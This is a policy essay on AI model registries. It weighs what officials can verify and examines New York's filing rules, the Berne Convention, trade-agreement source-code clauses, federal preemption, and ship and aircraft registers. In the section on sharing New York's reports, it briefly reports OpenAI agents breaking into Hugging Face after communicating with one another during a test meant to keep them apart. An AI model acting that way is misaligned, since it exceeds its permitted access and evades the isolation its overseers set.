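Officials could check some kinds of entry in an AI registry much more easily than others. Hadfield's 2026 version of the registry covers compute, the sources of training data, the developer's tests, and what the developer knows about a model's abilities and risks. She would penalize fraud and incomplete disclosure, but officials would have to discover a false entry before they could punish it.

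| Entry | What officials could compare it with | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, contacts | Company registers; a phone call | Easy to check |
| Owners | Share records and securities filings | Easy for direct owners, harder behind trusts and funds |
| Training compute | Cloud bills, chip counts, electricity use, training logs | Officials can check with access |
| Test results | A repeat of the tests on the same model | Officials can check with access |
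| Sources of training data | Contracts, logs, samples of the data | Mostly a matter of trust |
| Known risks | Internal documents and staff | Mostly a matter of trust |

New York requires only the items in the first two rows. Its requirement to name people who "beneficially own" five percent of a private developer could have the same problem as the overseas register if an investor holds its share through several layers of companies.

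Officials could check a developer's reported compute against many other records, such as cloud bills and electricity use. Suppose a developer reports 4 × 10^25 operations, but its cloud bills show that it rented 30,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieved 40 percent of that speed, the chips could have performed about 10^26 operations. They would also have used roughly 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The developer may have a good explanation, such as using most of the chips to serve customers, but officials would know to ask about the discrepancy, and the cloud company has no obvious reason to support a false answer.

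A stronger check would repeat part of the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a version of this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer keeps its data, its code and regular saved copies of the model. An inspector starts from one saved copy, runs the next stretch of training and checks whether the result matches the next copy. If a developer had falsified a tenth of the stretches, an inspector who repeated 20 at random would have an 88 percent chance of picking at least one false stretch (1 − 0.9^20). If the whole run had 1,000 stretches, the inspection would use 2 percent of the original compute, or about $2 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

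However, large clusters don't give exactly the same result twice, because the chips may add up numbers in a different order. Inspectors would have to accept a near match, and a skilled forger could exploit the margin. The check also wouldn't reveal a second training run the company hadn't disclosed.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) treats most of these questions as unsolved, including how an outsider could confirm what data a developer used, what work a group of chips performed, and whether the model an auditor tested is the one customers get. A year later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gave a more hopeful assessment, describing six largely independent ways to check large AI projects, among them security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Developers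 could not easily defeat all six at once. But much of the technology did not yet exist in a tested form, so a registry that opens soon will depend mainly on documents, inspections and people.

Officials could repeat a developer's safety tests if they had access to the model, and a registered hash would help them confirm that they had the right one. They could then show that a reported score was wrong, but they would find it much harder to show that the developer had run ten tests and reported the best nine, or had prompted the model so carelessly that it failed tasks it could have done.

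Statements about training data are harder still to check. An inspector might ask whether a particular book was in the data. Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that statistical methods for answering this from the model alone did barely better than guessing in most of the settings they tried. An inspector could examine the developer's stored data instead, but would have to trust that the developer had handed over all of it.

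The *Unicolors* rule, which excuses honest mistakes, makes sense for a misreported number of chips. It would fit known risks less well, because whether a risk is known depends on what people inside the company believed. If a developer must disclose only the risks it knows about, it can disclose less by not looking for them. The registry could reduce this advantage by giving every developer the same list of dangers and asking which ones it had tested for. Officials could prove a false "yes" fairly easily and use the "no" answers to decide what to investigate.

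A state guarantee of the whole entry would therefore be unwise. A land fund can usually limit its payment to the value of a plot. The harm from a model could be far larger, and officials would be vouching for statements they could not check. The grades of title in English land registration are a better precedent. The registrar gives freehold land one of three grades, depending on how good the evidence is. An AI registry could mark each claim in an entry as checked, open to inspection or made by the developer alone. A hospital's buyer or a safety official could then see which claims rested only on the developer's word.

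### New York's two-year filing

New York's two-year renewal is reasonable for facts about a company. Addresses and major owners don't change often, and developers must also refile after a material change. But section 1428, as published by the New York State Senate, sets no deadline for that refiling, unlike China's rules for algorithm filings. A developer could take several months to refile and still argue that it had acted promptly.

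The same section penalizes a developer that "submits false information" and does not say that the developer must have known it was false. The office could choose to be lenient with honest mistakes, but it would do better to adopt a rule that gives developers a short period to correct them without penalty. Otherwise a company that finds an old mistake in its statement has some reason not to report it.

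Two years would be much too long to wait between updates to facts about models. Between February and November 2025, Anthropic released seven models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. At that pace, a list of its models would be missing about 17 releases after two years. It would still be missing about four after six months, the interval McKernon and colleagues propose between confirmations.

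However, the existing wording might solve much of this problem if New York's office used its power to add questions about models. A new frontier model would arguably be a material change to a statement that listed the old ones, so each release would require a new filing. The office could accept a copy of the report that the developer must publish at release, with a few extra fields. For models in internal use, it could attach the update to the regular risk summaries.

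## Abolition by treaty: the Berne Convention and copyright formalities

A developer's New York statement, even if kept up to date, does not count as a filing in the European Union or China. Nineteenth-century authors had the same problem, because each country granted copyright on its own terms and many required their own filings. The Berne Convention of 1886 let authors secure copyright in all member countries by meeting the formalities of their home country. A 1908 revision barred members from requiring any filing as a condition of a foreign author's copyright, and most members soon dropped formalities for their own authors too.

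### Selling one book in many countries

Before filing abroad, an author had to find out whether the country protected foreign authors. Ginsburg (2016), in *Berne-Forbidden Formalities and Mass Digitization*, explains that without a treaty some countries protected only books first published there. To be protected in several such countries, an author had to publish in all of them at nearly the same time, complete the local formalities in each, and be able to prove the dates later.

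In 1864 the American novelist Maria Cummins published *Haunted Hearts* first in London, while spending a few days in Canada. The House of Lords later accepted that this short stay in a British colony was enough to give her British copyright.

Bilateral treaties removed the need for such trips, but an author usually still had to complete the other country's formalities, and a treaty could add new ones. The 1840 treaty between Austria and Sardinia required an author who wanted to control translations to reserve that right and use it within six months.

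An author who wanted protection in ten countries therefore had to follow ten sets of rules, often before anyone knew whether the book would sell abroad. Most books would not have been worth the trouble. A frontier developer is in a much easier position, since by the time it files anywhere it has already decided to spend heavily on the model and expects customers in every large market.

### Filing only at home

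In 1858 authors met in Brussels for the first international congress on their rights. They asked for protection in every country once they had completed the formalities in their own country. Ten countries signed the Berne Convention on roughly those terms in 1886. A French novelist who had deposited her book in Paris had no further formalities to complete in Germany or Spain, though a foreign court could ask her for an official certificate that she had complied with French law.

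The rule failed because compliance was hard to prove. Ginsburg reports that authors struggled to show foreign authorities that they had completed the formalities at home. A judge might have to decide, years later and from papers in another language, whether a foreign publisher had followed its own country's law.

At a conference in Berlin in 1908, the members dropped all formalities for foreign authors. They also made protection abroad independent of protection in the author's home country, so an author who lost protection at home by forgetting a filing kept it abroad.

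The Berlin rule let each government impose formalities on its own authors, but few wanted to. According to van Gompel, Germany had already abolished formalities for books and music in 1901 and for art and photographs in 1907. Britain followed in 1911, the Netherlands in 1912 and France in 1925. The German dates suggest that the treaty sped up a change already under way. Phenomenal World connects that change with a theory of copyright derived from Immanuel Kant, who thought authors had an innate right to control how their thoughts reached the public. A lawmaker who believed this would find it odd for authors to lose that right by failing to complete a formality.

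Ginsburg gives two further reasons why a rule for foreigners tends to spread to everyone. No government can treat its own authors much worse than foreign ones for long. And an author can now escape strict rules at home by first publishing online from another country, which may make that country the work's legal origin.

### The American detour

The United States stayed out of the Berne Convention for a century. From 1891 it offered copyright to foreign authors who completed the American formalities, but a book also had to be printed from type set in the United States. The typesetting requirement protected American printers from competition and did not help identify the owner. American publishers often obtained Berne protection by publishing a book in Canada on the same day as in the United States.

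The Universal Copyright Convention of 1952 was a compromise between the two camps. A member could keep its formalities, but it had to treat a foreign work as having satisfied them if every copy carried the © symbol, the owner's name and the year of first publication. A Brazilian publisher could meet the requirements of every member by printing one line. The convention still let countries require renewal after a long enough first term, and require a step such as depositing a copy before the owner could sue. The United States used both exceptions.

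By the 1980s the United States was exporting films, music and software on a huge scale and wanted other countries to protect them. Congress unanimously approved membership of Berne in 1988, and it took effect in March 1989. Congress changed US law as little as it could. It made copyright notices optional, but the Senate and House disagreed about registration. The Senate wanted to let all owners sue without registering, while the House wanted to keep the requirement. They compromised by exempting only foreign works, so a Hollywood studio must still register a film before suing over it.

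Copyright owners had to file for renewal until 1992, when Congress made it automatic for works first copyrighted between 1964 and 1977. Older works had already finished their first term, and those that nobody had renewed stayed in the public domain.

Foreign works were different, because Berne requires a new member to restore copyrights that are still running in their home countries. The United States put this off when it joined in 1989 and acted after signing TRIPS, a 1994 agreement that repeats most of Berne's rules and adds the threat of trade sanctions. From January 1996, many foreign works that had lost American protection because of a missing notice or renewal regained it. Led by the conductor Lawrence Golan, musicians and others who had been using these works for free sued and lost 6–2 in the Supreme Court in 2012.

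Congress did use one new formality to soften the change. A company that had been selling a foreign film while the film was in the public domain could continue until the copyright owner filed a notice with the Copyright Office or sent one to the company. The company then had twelve months to sell its remaining stock. Ginsburg considers this compatible with Berne, which lets each country set the conditions on which it restores old copyrights.

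### What Article 5(2) forbids

Article 5(2) of the current text of *The Berne Convention* (1971) provides that the "enjoyment" and the "exercise" of an author's rights "shall not be subject to any formality". Ginsburg takes "enjoyment" to mean the existence and scope of the rights, and "exercise" to mean their enforcement. A country therefore can't refuse copyright to a foreign novel because it is unregistered, or bar the novelist from suing until she registers.

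The ban covers only steps that are specific to copyright. Courts may still apply general rules of litigation, such as charging every plaintiff a fee and requiring her to prove her case.

| Requirement for a foreign author | Position under Article 5(2) |
|---|---|
| Register or print a notice to get copyright | Forbidden |
| Renew during the minimum term, usually the author's life plus 50 years | Forbidden |
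| Renew to get extra years beyond the minimum | Allowed |
| Register before suing | Forbidden |
| Register to have the entry count as evidence | Allowed |
| Register to claim statutory damages | Disputed |
| Deposit a copy or pay a fine, with the copyright unaffected | Allowed |

American law protects many older films for 95 years from publication, while Berne requires only 50, so Congress could make owners file to keep the last 45 years of protection.

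Scholars disagree about whether the Berne Convention lets a country make statutory damages depend on registration, as section 412 of the US Copyright Act does. Before the United States joined Berne, an official working group told Congress that it could keep section 412, because an unregistered owner could still sue for actual losses. On this view, a country may attach conditions to a remedy it never had to offer. Ginsburg calls this a fallacy, since the treaty refers to the "means of redress" without separating basic remedies from generous ones. Sprigman (2013) takes nearly the opposite view in *Berne's Vanishing Ban on Formalities*. A summary of the paper on AcaWiki, a wiki about academic papers, quotes his claim that a country could even limit the owner of an unregistered work to "some sort of fixed payment".

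Ginsburg is more persuasive than Sprigman about his fixed payment, because an author who can never stop a publisher from copying her book, and can only collect a fee set by the state, has lost much of what copyright is for. Section 412 is a closer case. Ginsburg's reading of the text is persuasive, but no government has brought a trade complaint against the section, and foreign owners who want statutory damages have registered.

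She also thinks the treaty rules out the proposal from Samuelson's group to make unregistered works easier to reuse lawfully. The proposal would leave the copyright in place but make its scope depend on registration, and scope is part of "enjoyment".

Legal deposit survived the ban because, as in the Valancourt dispute, a publisher who withholds books risks a fine but keeps the copyright.

### Could a treaty abolish model registries?

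Developers have some of the complaints that authors had in 1858. If ten governments each required an entry and two confirmations for every model, a company that releases seven models a year would make 210 filings for each year's models. A few employees could handle that, though a novelist never could have, so the number of filings alone is a weak reason for abolition. Conflicting definitions would annoy developers more. Governments might count training compute differently or disagree about when a model is new, and the company's lawyers would have to keep its answers consistent.

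Developers have a stronger argument against multiple registries than authors had, because registration could expose their trade secrets. A deposited book was already on sale, while a registry might hold a description of how a company trains its models, and each extra registry is another place from which a thief could steal it. If each registry had a 2 percent chance of a serious leak in a given year, and the risks were independent, ten registries would have about an 18 percent chance of at least one such leak (1 − 0.98^10). This argument applies only to secret information, not to details such as a business address.

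Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a European rule also falls mainly on foreign companies, even if it treats every company alike. Berne's requirement of equal treatment would not help them, and their governments may call the rule a disguised trade barrier.

Berne's abolition of copyright formalities is a poor parallel for model registration. Berne removed conditions on a private right, but a developer gains no private right by registering a model. Article 17 of the treaty also expressly lets governments control or prohibit the circulation of any work. A censor can therefore ban a film from cinemas without breaching the treaty.

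The United States tested this distinction at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Chinese law then denied copyright to works whose publication it prohibited, including those that failed the censors' review. In 2009 a WTO panel held that China could not withhold copyright from these works. The ruling left the review system in place, and China amended its copyright law the next year.

That case shows what a model registry can do without breaking copyright treaties. A government can fine an unregistered developer or keep its model off the market. Cancelling the copyright in the developer's software would probably break Berne and TRIPS, which both protect foreign programs without formalities. New York, the EU and China don't threaten developers with loss of copyright.

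The politics also differ. Every country that joined Berne had authors who wanted to sell abroad, so each government got something in return for its concession. A ban on model registries would mostly benefit companies from two countries. A government without a frontier developer would give up information and gain nothing, unless a more powerful trading partner offered something in exchange, such as lower tariffs.

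If governments try to reduce duplicate filings, they should avoid the 1886 rule that authors need file only at home. Under that rule, an author from a country without formalities could sell anywhere without filing, which was acceptable because the aim was to protect authors. An American developer today has no federal register to file in. New York's statement contains nothing about models, so the European Commission would learn nothing about them if it accepted that statement in place of its own notification.

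The 1952 convention offers a better pattern. Governments could agree on one standard set of facts, and each could accept the same document as satisfying its own filing rule if it received a copy. Van Gompel similarly recommends that any new copyright registers use common standards and exchange data. Proving compliance abroad would also be far easier than in 1886, since an official can check a registration number online in seconds.

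Governments should be wary of making broad promises by treaty not to regulate AI developers, because treaties are hard to undo. In 2011 a committee of experts advising the European Commission suggested amending Berne so that authors would need to register to exercise their rights in full. Van Gompel points out that this would require unanimous agreement, as well as changes to TRIPS and a 1996 copyright treaty, which repeat Berne's ban on formalities. The ban, which European lawmakers adopted for printed books, therefore still limits how their successors can deal with photographs on the internet.

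### Source code in trade agreements

The closest equivalent to a Berne rule for software is a clause in many recent trade agreements that restricts demands for source code. Under a strong version, Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), none of the three governments may require a company from another member to hand over source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The agreement defines an algorithm broadly, as a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result.

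An exception lets a regulator or court demand source code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, if it protects the code from unauthorized disclosure. Canadian officials could therefore ask an American developer for code after a serious incident. They would have more trouble justifying a rule that every developer must deposit its code before selling anything.

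Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries that Britain has since joined, is narrower. It covers source code in mass-market software, excludes software used for critical infrastructure and doesn't mention algorithms. It lets a government require changes to source code needed to comply with the law, but it has no exception for investigations as explicit as the USMCA's.

Governments are still adding such clauses. The EU and Singapore signed a digital trade agreement in May 2025, in force since February 2026, that protects source code, with exceptions for regulators and courts. A broader clause in the agreement Malaysia and the United States signed in October 2025 bars demands for technology, production processes and other proprietary knowledge as conditions of doing business.

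| What a registry might ask for | Effect of a source-code clause on a routine demand |
|---|---|
| Names, owners and contacts | None |
| Training compute and test results | None |
| General description of the architecture | Probably none, though a step-by-step account of the training method might count as an algorithm under the USMCA |
| Hash of the weights | None, since nobody can recover the file from it |
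| The weights themselves | Unclear |
| Training code or safety software | Restricted, except in a specific investigation |

It is unclear whether the USMCA clause covers model weights, because training produces them, while people (or now often AI systems) write source code. On an ordinary reading, it does not. A developer would reply that weights serve the same function as source code in an older program, and that revealing them would do more damage than revealing source code would. The Malaysian wording would support this argument far better, since a model's weights are plainly proprietary knowledge.

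A demand backed only by a fine may also fall outside these clauses, which forbid demands made as a condition of sale or use. Deposit requirements survived Berne on much the same distinction. But judges might reject the distinction if the fine were so large that no company could stay in the market without handing over the code.

None of the existing AI registers seems to conflict with these clauses. New York doesn't require developers to submit code, and the EU requires only a calculation of compute with its notification. The Commission can demand source code when it evaluates a particular model, but this resembles the investigations that the clauses usually allow. None of these agreements covers European demands on American developers anyway. The clauses do support the earlier suggestion of combining hashes with inspection.

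American support for the clauses has also wavered. In October 2023 the Biden administration stopped backing a source-code clause in WTO talks on digital trade, to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies, and the 2024 text had no such clause. The Trump administration then went back to seeking such commitments from individual countries. A registry that needed routine access to code would therefore depend on American policy at the time its government last negotiated with the United States.

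### Federal law and the states

American authors faced duplicate formalities at home before they faced them abroad. Between 1783 and 1786, twelve of the thirteen states passed their own copyright laws, and several required registration. Noah Webster travelled from state to state to lobby for laws that would protect his spelling book. Maryland and Pennsylvania suspended their laws until every other state had passed one, and since Delaware never did, those two laws never took effect. Under the federal act of 1790, a single filing covered the whole country.

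State law continued to protect unpublished works until the 1976 Copyright Act *preempted* most of that protection, meaning that federal law displaced state law on the same subject. The Act gave authors automatic federal copyright instead.

Preemption can also create a filing duty, as it did for sound recordings made before 1972. Congress left these to the states until 2018, when it brought them into a federal scheme. Their owners must now file a list of the recordings with the Copyright Office before they can claim statutory damages.

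The attempt to displace state AI laws began without a federal law to replace them. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information, and threatened some states' broadband funding. It directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month.

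A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Congress can override one, and so can a federal agency if Congress has given it the power. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's claim that no agency can override state law is too broad, but it is probably right about the FCC, whose powers mainly concern communication by wire and radio. A developer's report to a state office about who owns the company has little to do with that kind of communication.

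The task force could still ask a court to strike down New York's law on constitutional grounds. Addicting Info's October 2026 explainer, *Who gets to regulate AI?*, treats a court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech, because it forced them to express opinions on contested subjects. New York's list of developers would be one of the harder state rules to attack, because a company's address is a fact rather than an opinion. New York also requires safety frameworks in which developers must explain how they judge catastrophic risk, and these are more exposed to that argument.

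Congress is the more serious threat. In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would override certain state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The override would apply to state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The New York register closely fits that description because it covers only developers and bars them from developing a frontier model without a current statement.

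The 269-page draft, called the Great American AI Act, would also require twice-yearly audits of leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. If Congress adopted such a plan, officials would probably learn more from the audits than from New York's form, and someone would have to keep a list of the companies due for audit. Like the 1976 change, this would replace a state system with a federal one, whereas a freeze without the audits would only remove the register.

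Congress had passed neither by early December 2026, so New York's deadline of 1 January 2027 still stands. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterm elections, but thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Some on the right also support disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois and calls mandated transparency the right starting point. A national standard therefore seems more likely to keep some duty to report than to abolish it, though it might well drop the state lists.

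Even a temporary freeze could do lasting damage in New York. Registered developers pay for the office that supervises them, so suspending registration might also cut off its money, and the staff would have left by the time the freeze ended. A registration rule for the state's own suppliers would be safer, because the federal law proposed in Trump's order would leave states free to decide how they buy and use AI.

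### Sharing New York's reports

States can also reduce duplication by sharing the reports they receive. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that New York pass confidential safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. His main concern is internal models, which companies sometimes run with fewer safeguards than their public products. He cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. These agents had found a way to communicate with one another during a test that should have kept them apart.

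Financial regulation provides a good precedent for letting companies file once for several regulators. A mortgage lender that wants to work in twenty states enters its details in a shared national licensing system, and each state's regulator uses that record to make its own decision. In 2008 Congress told the states to license individual mortgage brokers and loan officers through the system or have the federal government do it for them. The states kept their powers, and applicants no longer had to give each state the same information in a different form.

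Sharing the disclosure statements would achieve little, because the list of developers is public and the rest is mostly addresses and owners. Sharing the incident reports and the summaries of risk from internal models would be more useful. California already receives similar summaries, so sharing them would mainly help states with no frontier AI law, which currently have no right to see any of this material. An official in Texas, for example, could learn that a model used by hospitals there had behaved dangerously in a test.

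Sharing the reports with more recipients also increases the risk of leaks, and a state with a broad public-records law might have to release what New York had promised to keep private. New York could begin with a few states that give the reports the same legal protection and have someone able to understand them. The plan would also depend entirely on New York's law, so if a federal freeze stopped developers from reporting to New York, the other states would receive no reports.

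## Registers that work across borders: ships and aircraft

The Berne Convention bars countries from requiring foreign authors to register before they get copyright, but the treaties on ships and aircraft require registration. A ship that trades between countries must be on one country's register, and so must an airliner. Each country decides which ships and aircraft to accept, so owners can choose among registers. Whether that leads to lax registers depends largely on who else can turn the ship or aircraft away.

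### Choosing a flag

No country governs the high seas, so international law ties each ship to a *flag state*, the country that registers it. Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the flag state must keep a register and control the safety and crewing of its ships. A ship may sail under only one flag. If it seems to have none, a warship of any country may board it and check its papers. An EU naval force did this in the Arabian Sea on 1 December 2026 and confirmed that the oil tanker *Soufia 1* was stateless (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*).

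The convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but doesn't define one. *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, a guide by the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, explains that each state sets its own conditions for granting its flag. In 1997 Guinea seized the *Saiga*, a tanker flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and later argued that the ship had no genuine link with that country. An international tribunal ruled in 1999 that the link is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, and that other countries cannot treat a registration as invalid because the link is weak.

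Some countries run closed registries, which accept only ships with local owners or crews. An *open registry* also accepts foreign owners, and critics call its flag a "flag of convenience". In 1922 an American company moved two liners to Panama's registry so they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Owners today are more likely to want low taxes, freedom to hire crews from any country, or privacy. The ten largest open registries now hold 55 percent of the world's merchant tonnage, according to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, by the German shipping research institute ISL.

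The world fleet could carry 2.53 billion deadweight tons at the start of 2026, according to UN figures reported in *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption* (Schuler, 2026). Three of the largest registers account for 44 percent of that capacity, based on figures in *Maritime and other transport* (2026) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. Deadweight is the weight a ship can carry, while gross tonnage reflects its size. The September figures, from allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry* (2026), are in gross tons.

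| Flag | Capacity, January 2026 (million deadweight tons) | Share of world capacity | Size, September 2026 (million gross tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 447 | 18% | 317.4 |
| Panama | 350 | 14% | 196.0 |
| Marshall Islands | 318 | 13% | 212.7 |

The largest shipowning countries are Greece, China and Japan. An American company runs Liberia's register day to day, under the supervision of Liberia's maritime authority. Maritime revenue brings the Liberian government about $30 million a year, or roughly $4,900 for each of its 6,167 registered ships. The amount per ship is small for the owner of a large tanker, but the total is important to Liberia's budget.

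In 1986 a UN conference tried to define what the genuine link requires. Under its convention, each flag state would have had to ensure that some of a ship's owners or crew were its nationals, and that someone in the country could answer for the ship. The convention needs 40 member states with at least a quarter of the world's tonnage to take effect, and only 15 had joined by March 2020. Those 15 included Liberia, which has a large fleet, so the number of countries was probably a bigger obstacle than the tonnage. Panama, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas, which all earn money by registering foreign ships, did not join.

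### Why the largest open registers are fairly strict

The biggest ship registers open to foreign owners have respectable safety records, even though competition for ships could lead them to lower their standards. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas each had at most one negative mark on 19 measures. The International Chamber of Shipping, which compiles the table, is a shipowners' association. Some of the measures record only whether a country has ratified certain treaties, but others use the results of port inspections, which the flag state does not control.

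Those inspections are the main remedy for lax flags. Under an agreement that European maritime authorities reached in Paris in 1982, inspectors board foreign ships in port and can hold an unsafe one until its owner repairs it. They apply the main safety treaties even to ships registered in countries that never joined those treaties. The authorities rank flags by how often inspectors detain their ships and inspect ships from badly ranked flags more often. A delay can cost an owner tens of thousands of dollars a day, so a register with a poor record loses customers that trade with Europe.

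Age might explain some of the good results, since newer ships tend to have fewer defects and the average Liberian ship is only 12.6 years old. But Panama also does well in the table, with ships that average 19.5 years.

Lenders also influence the choice of flag. In 2026 Panama removed operators linked to a Hong Kong company from two canal ports, and Chinese authorities began to examine Panamanian ships more closely. Some Chinese leasing companies then refused to finance new ships unless the owners moved vessels away from Panama's flag, a demand that had more to do with politics than with safety. Panama's registered tonnage fell 15 percent in eight months. In 2025 Panama had also stopped accepting tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old, to distance itself from ships that evade sanctions, and the figures don't separate the effect of this age limit from that of the Chinese pressure.

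### Flags that no government granted

When the larger open registers became stricter, some of the ships they rejected kept sailing by other means. Many belonged to the "shadow fleet", the mostly old ships that carry Russian oil and gas despite Western sanctions. *Russian flag refuge* (2026), a briefing by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, which tracks the trade, reports that Barbados and Palau removed every sanctioned shadow vessel from their registers under diplomatic pressure. Panama cut its number by almost two-thirds. Many ships then sailed under false flags, claiming the nationality of a country that had not registered them.

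European governments responded by detaining such ships, and the number of shadow vessels with false flags fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026. But Russia had added 107 vessels to its register since January 2025, and more than half had flown a false flag after coming under sanctions. Enforcement had moved many of them from no register to a real one, which gave them legal standing but did not make them safer. When the Russian gas carrier *Arctic Metagaz* exploded in March 2026 and drifted around the Mediterranean for more than a month, Russia mounted no salvage operation, and Libya, Malta and Italy had to manage the danger. Russia's link with a ship that carries Russian gas is surely more genuine than Liberia's with a Greek tanker, so a genuine link does not guarantee that the flag state will supervise the ship.

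IMO's count of ships flying false flags is still rising, from 529 in April 2026 to 587 in November, according to Schuler. The count also includes ships outside the Russian trade, and IMO keeps a ship on the list until a new flag accepts it. The listed ships make up only about half a percent of the world's ships, but many are tankers. Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration* cites the data company Windward, which found 290 tankers broadcasting fraudulent flags in early 2026, 88 percent of them linked to Western sanctions.

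Some criminals invent a whole register by building a convincing website, posing as a country's shipping office and selling forged certificates. The Democratic Republic of the Congo first raised the problem at IMO in 2017, after finding about 73 ships using its flag without permission. Nearly 40 countries have now reported such misuse, and some of them don't run an international register. Maritime Logistics Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that the European port inspectors have also raised the issue of deceptive practices.

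IMO's *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships* (2026) recommend simple precautions. Before accepting a ship permanently, a register should get proof that the previous register has deleted it. It should also check the ship's IMO number, which stays the same even if the owner renames the ship. Anyone should be able to confirm a certificate on an official website. The guidelines are voluntary, so a country that profits from careless checks can ignore them. Poorer countries may also lack the means to follow them. Cameroon decided in 2026 to remove shadow-fleet ships after pressure from the EU, but allAfrica's *Can Cameroon Reclaim Its Maritime Flag After Shadow Fleet Abuse?* (2026) warns that gaps in the country's technology and capacity leave it exposed.

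A model registry should adopt all of these precautions. Chinese chatbots already have to display a filing number, and a dishonest company could copy another model's number. An online record that named the developer and the service would expose the copy. The registry could also give each model family a permanent number and record a new hash for each version.

### Aircraft nationality

The Chicago Convention of 1944, which almost every country has joined, gives an aircraft the nationality of the country that registers it. Under Article 18, an aircraft cannot be validly registered in two countries at once, but its owner may move it from one register to another. Letters on the fuselage, such as N for the United States and EI for Ireland, identify the register. The country of registration certifies that the aircraft is fit to fly, and other countries must accept the certificate if it meets the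 international minimum standards.

Aircraft owners can choose among registers too, but an airline gains less from a lenient one than a shipowner does. It needs an operating certificate from its home country and permission to serve each foreign country it flies to. The United States rates other countries' aviation authorities, and the EU publishes a list of banned airlines, so it can bar an unsafe airline wherever its aircraft are registered.

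The rule of single registration failed in 2022. Russian airlines were flying hundreds of aircraft leased from foreign companies, many of them on Bermuda's register. After Russia invaded Ukraine, sanctions forced the owners to end the leases, and Bermuda, which could no longer check the aircraft, suspended their safety certificates. Russia entered the aircraft in its own register without waiting for Bermuda to delete them, and its airlines kept flying them. The convention made the second registration invalid but provided no way to recover the aircraft.

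### One loan through the International Registry

A national aircraft register exists mainly for safety and often doesn't settle who has a financial claim on an aircraft. Airlines borrow heavily against their aircraft, which may be in another country by the time a lender wants one back. The Cape Town Convention of 2001 and its aircraft protocol created a separate International Registry for these claims, which has operated from Dublin since 2006. A private company runs it under the supervision of the UN's civil aviation agency.

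Suppose an airline in a member country wants to borrow money from a bank to buy an aircraft. Before they sign the loan, the bank searches the registry, finds no other claims and files notice of its expected claim. It identifies the airframe and each engine by maker, model and serial number, because airlines move engines between aircraft. The airline consents electronically, no official reads the contract, and the filing becomes visible to anyone who searches.

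On 10 March the airline also pledges the aircraft to a second lender as security for a $30 million loan. This lender doesn't search the registry and doesn't file until 20 March. The bank completes its loan on 15 March, and its priority dates back to its first filing on 3 March. If the airline later defaults and the aircraft sells for $50 million, the bank gets its $40 million and the second lender gets the remaining $10 million.

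The order of filing decides the matter, even if the second lender signed its contract first and the bank knew about that unfiled contract. This rule can be unfair in a particular case, but it spares judges in several countries from having to decide who knew what, and it gives every lender a strong reason to file at once. The registry pays for losses caused by its own errors, but unlike a state land registry, which guarantees title, it does not guarantee the facts in a filing.

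Priority is of little use if the bank can't recover the aircraft, so the airline also signs an authorization that lets the bank ask the national aviation authority to deregister the aircraft and allow its export. In countries that chose the stricter of the protocol's insolvency rules, an insolvent airline has a fixed period, often 60 days, to cure its defaults or hand the aircraft over.

More than 80 states and the European Union have joined the convention, and the registry has taken well over a million filings. The evidence on financing costs is weaker. A 1998 study by the economists Anthony Saunders and Ingo Walter predicted savings of several billion dollars a year, but it was written before the treaty existed. Export credit agencies have since given discounts. In 2003 the American agency offered to cut its fee from 3 percent to 2 percent for buyers in countries that adopted the treaty,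 which would save the airline in the example $400,000. Later rules agreed through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, allowed cuts of up to 10 percent in the minimum premium. Governments set these discounts partly to encourage countries to join, so the discounts don't measure how much less risk a private lender would see.

Lenders also look at whether courts follow the treaty. India had joined, but when the airline Go First entered insolvency in 2023, an Indian tribunal froze the airline's assets. The leasing companies waited about a year to get their aircraft back. India passed a law in 2025 to put the treaty fully into effect. Russia had also joined, but that did not help the owners of the aircraft it kept.

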